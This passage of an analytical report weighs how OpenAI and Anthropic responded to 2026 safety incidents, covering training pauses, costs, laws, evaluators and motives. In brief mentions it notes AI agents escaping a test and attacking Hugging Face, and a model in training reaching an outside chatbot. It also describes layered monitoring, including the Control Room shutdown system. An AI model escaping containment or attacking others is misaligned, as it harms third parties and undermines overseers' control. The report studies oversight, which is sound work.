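Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had tried to apply pressure from inside by emailing executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say that no new security measures followed. The New York Times saw the messages, and DT Next republished its report as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could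 have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had slowed some of its AI development. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. In September a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a configuration error, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

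OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, still gave the model as an example of one the company was holding back. OpenAI also said it now required safety cases, which are reasoned arguments that a system is safe enough for its next stage, and that these slowed its releases.

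The cost is difficult to work out. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" but gave no total. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts estimated that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing that some parts of training need. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that this does not mean OpenAI spends 20% of its computing on safety. If the monitored work takes 30 of every 100 units of computing, monitoring it adds six units.

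The restrictions also moved a lot of work to other models instead of stopping it. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that chip use by Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but that other models took up about 85% of the difference. OpenAI therefore gave up only about nine of every 100 units of computing that Astra-class models had used. The restrictions may still have been worthwhile, since they were meant to restrain the riskiest models.

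Outside pressure has increased supervision at OpenAI, but machines do most of the new supervising. Inexpensive detectors examine a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more capable AI agents. A central system called Control Room can then stop a job within 35 seconds. People still have to approve the safety case for each job in which a model acts as an agent, but the largest cost OpenAI has quantified is for computing rather than human attention.

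### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic made its main announcement on 30 November, in the second part of Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The company had postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. According to Scripps News, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

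Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. But smaller training projects are continuing, and he expects them to make up part of the lost time, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Glass.ai's estimate of 119 safety staff was probably too low, but even if Anthropic already had 400, another 100 would be a large increase. At a guessed $1 million each per year, 100 employees would cost $100 million a year, or about half a day of Anthropic's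 revenue. Anthropic is probably giving up more by losing the work they would have done on the next model.

The company is also trying out a rule that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer. If a developer trained such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would cover 12% of the time between models and a 90-day wait would cover 75%. Researchers could still use the previous model during the wait, so they would lose only the advantage of the newer one.

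These measures have to be weighed against Anthropic's speed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A developer that works twice as fast but stops for six weeks a year still makes as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92.

### Which pressures are binding

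Only some of the pressures on developers have legal force:

| Pressure | Is it binding? | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents |
| The EU's AI Act | Yes | Providers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce serious risks |
| The FTC's inquiry | Partly | The agency can demand answers, but the inquiry sets no safety standard |
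| The White House accord | No | Six companies promise internal controls and outside auditors |
| The staff letter of July | No | Employees ask the American government to slow the pace of development |
| The sale of shares to the public | Partly | The company must tell investors the truth about its risks, whatever it does about them |

California and Illinois have both passed laws regulating frontier developers. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose larger fines on providers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a developer with revenue of $50 billion.

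The clearest effect of the laws so far is that developers have produced safety documents. Mowshowitz notes on thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. He suspects that a developer could satisfy a legal requirement for risk reports without much effort. Still, he has found the published reports useful, partly because they often embarrass the companies. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their delays, both cited their own safety standards rather than a legal duty.

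The White House accord of September has no legal force, and the Tom's Hardware article *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* describes it as a promise to "self-police". But OpenAI cited it on 16 November when it signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

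Competition for a good reputation may have mattered more than the accord. In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access similar to employees', and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that this was the only one of Amodei's three proposed steps that Anthropic took without waiting for others. Both companies then gave less than full access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's promise, though he welcomes them because nobody forced the company to act. Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes the designs of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

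### Staff and victims

The July letter had 1,386 signatures. One signatory, the OpenAI researcher Jasmine Wang, guessed that the signatories were 8–10% of all employees of frontier developers. Glass.ai had counted only 373 safety staff at four of these companies, so many of the signatories probably didn't work on safety. A developer could replace a few unhappy safety researchers, but losing hundreds of engineers to a competitor would be a serious problem.

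Amodei says he asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in telling this story, and recruits may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them. Still, a few people with scarce skills could plausibly influence several companies this way.

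Staff also take risks when they speak up. Later in 2026 OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company says they mishandled sensitive information and denies firing them for raising concerns. The three dispute this, and thezvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that they believe their advocacy was the real reason. Whoever is right, OpenAI lost three people who had been pressing for outside checks, and their former colleagues may be more reluctant to talk to outsiders.

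Hugging Face was in a much better position than the hotelier whose guests cancelled their payments. It was well known and could identify who had harmed it, and its chief executive could get a meeting with OpenAI's executives. He asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing for cyber defence and for the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published a technical report a month later. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, doubts that such requests are enough. He argues in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that developers might slow down only if the law clearly makes them pay for the harm they cause.

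### Pressure to go faster

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November. The sale brought new disclosure, but also shareholders who expect rapid growth. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that quarterly results will make a delayed model look like a failure. It also points to Anthropic's large computing contracts. One of these, which The Information reported but Reuters could not verify, would commit the company to pay Google $200 billion over five years. That would be about $4.6 billion every six weeks, whether or not Anthropic was training a new model. The company could use the chips to serve customers during a delay, but a long pause in growth would leave it with bills it had expected to pay with revenue from new models.

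Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9% to $106.45 on 30 November, so shareholders did not punish the six-week delay announced that day. The shares had started at $83 in the flotation, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November. The day's rise added roughly $260 billion, and the delay can hardly have made Anthropic that much more valuable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that funds tracking MSCI's share indexes had to buy the stock that day, which may explain some of the rise.

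Not all rivals slowed down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta's acceleration. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source. OpenAI complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published his essay, OpenAI called for common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Askell, Brundage and Hadfield predicted something close to this in 2019.

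Governments have also resisted a general slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Trump rejected the idea in September and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". An agreement would also be hard to check. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

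The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing to let the armed forces use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When negotiations collapsed in late February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously kept for foreign adversaries. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company lost a $200 million contract and told a court that billions of dollars of revenue were at risk. In March a judge blocked both the designation and Trump's order as probable retaliation for the company's views, but a parallel designation was still in force in June.

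Anthropic's public fight with the Pentagon made a safety limit expensive to keep, but the company kept it. Its private valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* concludes that investors reward restraint they can see, as in this dispute, but not restraint in training, which they can't see. The rise in valuation is suggestive, but Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that its value might have risen just as much without the dispute.

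In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most powerful models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide within hours. A reported way around the models' safeguards prompted the order, but the government kept its evidence secret. Anthropic has since released new versions of both models. Such orders can quickly force a developer to withdraw a model already on sale, but they give developers little guidance about how much safety work would prevent another.

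### Fear, conviction or advantage

Fear of another incident best explains OpenAI's changes. Its executives had put release dates ahead of a warning about monitoring, then paid for monitoring after the attack. Most of the new measures also concern the kind of failure that had just embarrassed the company, in which agents escape a test and attack someone. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but that it had "underscored" their urgency. David Robinson, a former safety transparency lead at the company, says it generally fixes safety problems only after they appear.

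There is stronger evidence that Anthropic acted from conviction, because it had accepted delays before July. Besides the week it spent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that it had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Amodei says that no security incident prompted the delay announced in November. But in September he had named the attack on Hugging Face as one of two developments that convinced him the industry must slow down, so an incident at another company could have influenced him without being the immediate reason for the delay.

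Critics say Anthropic's motives are commercial. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* and judged Anthropic's leaders to be sincere. Even if they are, the company could still profit from what they believe. If it is ahead of other developers, a law that makes every developer wait 90 days would help it stay ahead.

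Tech Trenches criticises how Anthropic described a delay of more than a month. The company disclosed the delay to investors in its October prospectus as a risk to the business, then five weeks later presented it to the public as leadership on safety. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original November date, and the company kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares went on sale. Tech Trenches still accepts that there probably was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

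These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different behaviour. A company that fears embarrassment will prevent failures that would make the news, while one that wants to look careful will choose measures it can announce. Neither motive gives a company much reason to pay for checking whether the travel chatbot is telling guests to cancel their hotel payments. The changes in 2026 were mostly to containment, monitoring and security, and neither company has announced a comparable increase in human checking of everyday answers.

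### How one accident can raise everyone's effort

Some people who fund safety work think of each company's effort as settling at a level that depends on how much it expects to lose from failures. An incident raises that expectation at every company, so they all do more. The spending formula used earlier for society as a whole can show how this works for one company. Suppose that, without any safety work, the company expects to lose E from failures, and that spending k removes 63% of that loss. A company that cares only about money will want total safety spending of

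k × ln(E/k)

If E is $1 billion and k is $200 million, that comes to $322 million. If an accident at a rival convinces the company that E is $2 billion, the total rises to $461 million.

Suppose a charity pays for $100 million of the same work. The company still wants a total of $461 million, so it cuts its own spending to $361 million and nothing else changes. On this argument, charities should pay for work that companies would not fund themselves, such as research with no commercial use or ways to verify a treaty. If the extra work prevents visible failures for a few years, people may stop worrying, E may fall back to $1 billion, and the company may return to spending $322 million.

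Some argue that preventing small, visible failures could do harm, because such failures might persuade governments to act before a large one happens. This argument depends heavily on governments learning the right lesson. The attack on Hugging Face led to inquiries and a voluntary accord, but several other companies' systems still came under attack. The victims of a small failure also have no reason to accept harm for the sake of warning others.

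The industry did not act together in 2026, either. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that in August Anthropic saw no need to pause and Meta was speeding up. The companies may have judged their own risks differently, or some may have seen a rival's pause as a chance to catch up. The formula leaves out the second possibility, the one that worries people who think competition leaves safety work underfunded.

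### Whether the changes will last

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants voluntary slowdowns to become "commonplace" until the industry has safety standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026). But Constantin reports the view that market pressure will determine how long OpenAI keeps up its new measures. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that prepares for catastrophic risks in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

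Anthropic could show whether its effort lasts by repeating its July measurement, which found that about 6% of its research computing went to safety. Suppose that share rose to 12% by the end of 2026. If it was still near 12% after a year without a widely reported incident, the increase would have outlasted public attention. If it had fallen to 7%, fear would more likely explain the increase. Anthropic would need to publish its total research computing as well as the share, because 7% of a much larger total could support more safety research than 12% did before. It should also report how many of the 100 transferred employees were still doing safety work.

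Some tests will come sooner. Apollo's four months at OpenAI should end in about March 2027, and OpenAI will then have to decide whether to invite outsiders back. Anthropic has to decide in January whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin training. That decision would be particularly informative if a rival released a clearly better model just before it. If Anthropic still extended the delay and explained which standard it had not yet met, that would be strong evidence that it was acting from conviction.

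Researchers could also compare the measures the law requires with those companies adopted voluntarily. California requires incident reports, but embedded evaluators and the 14-day wait are voluntary. If the compulsory measures were still working in 2028 and the voluntary ones had lapsed, that would be good evidence that outside pressure needs legal force. If both had survived two quiet years, the incidents would have changed what developers consider normal.
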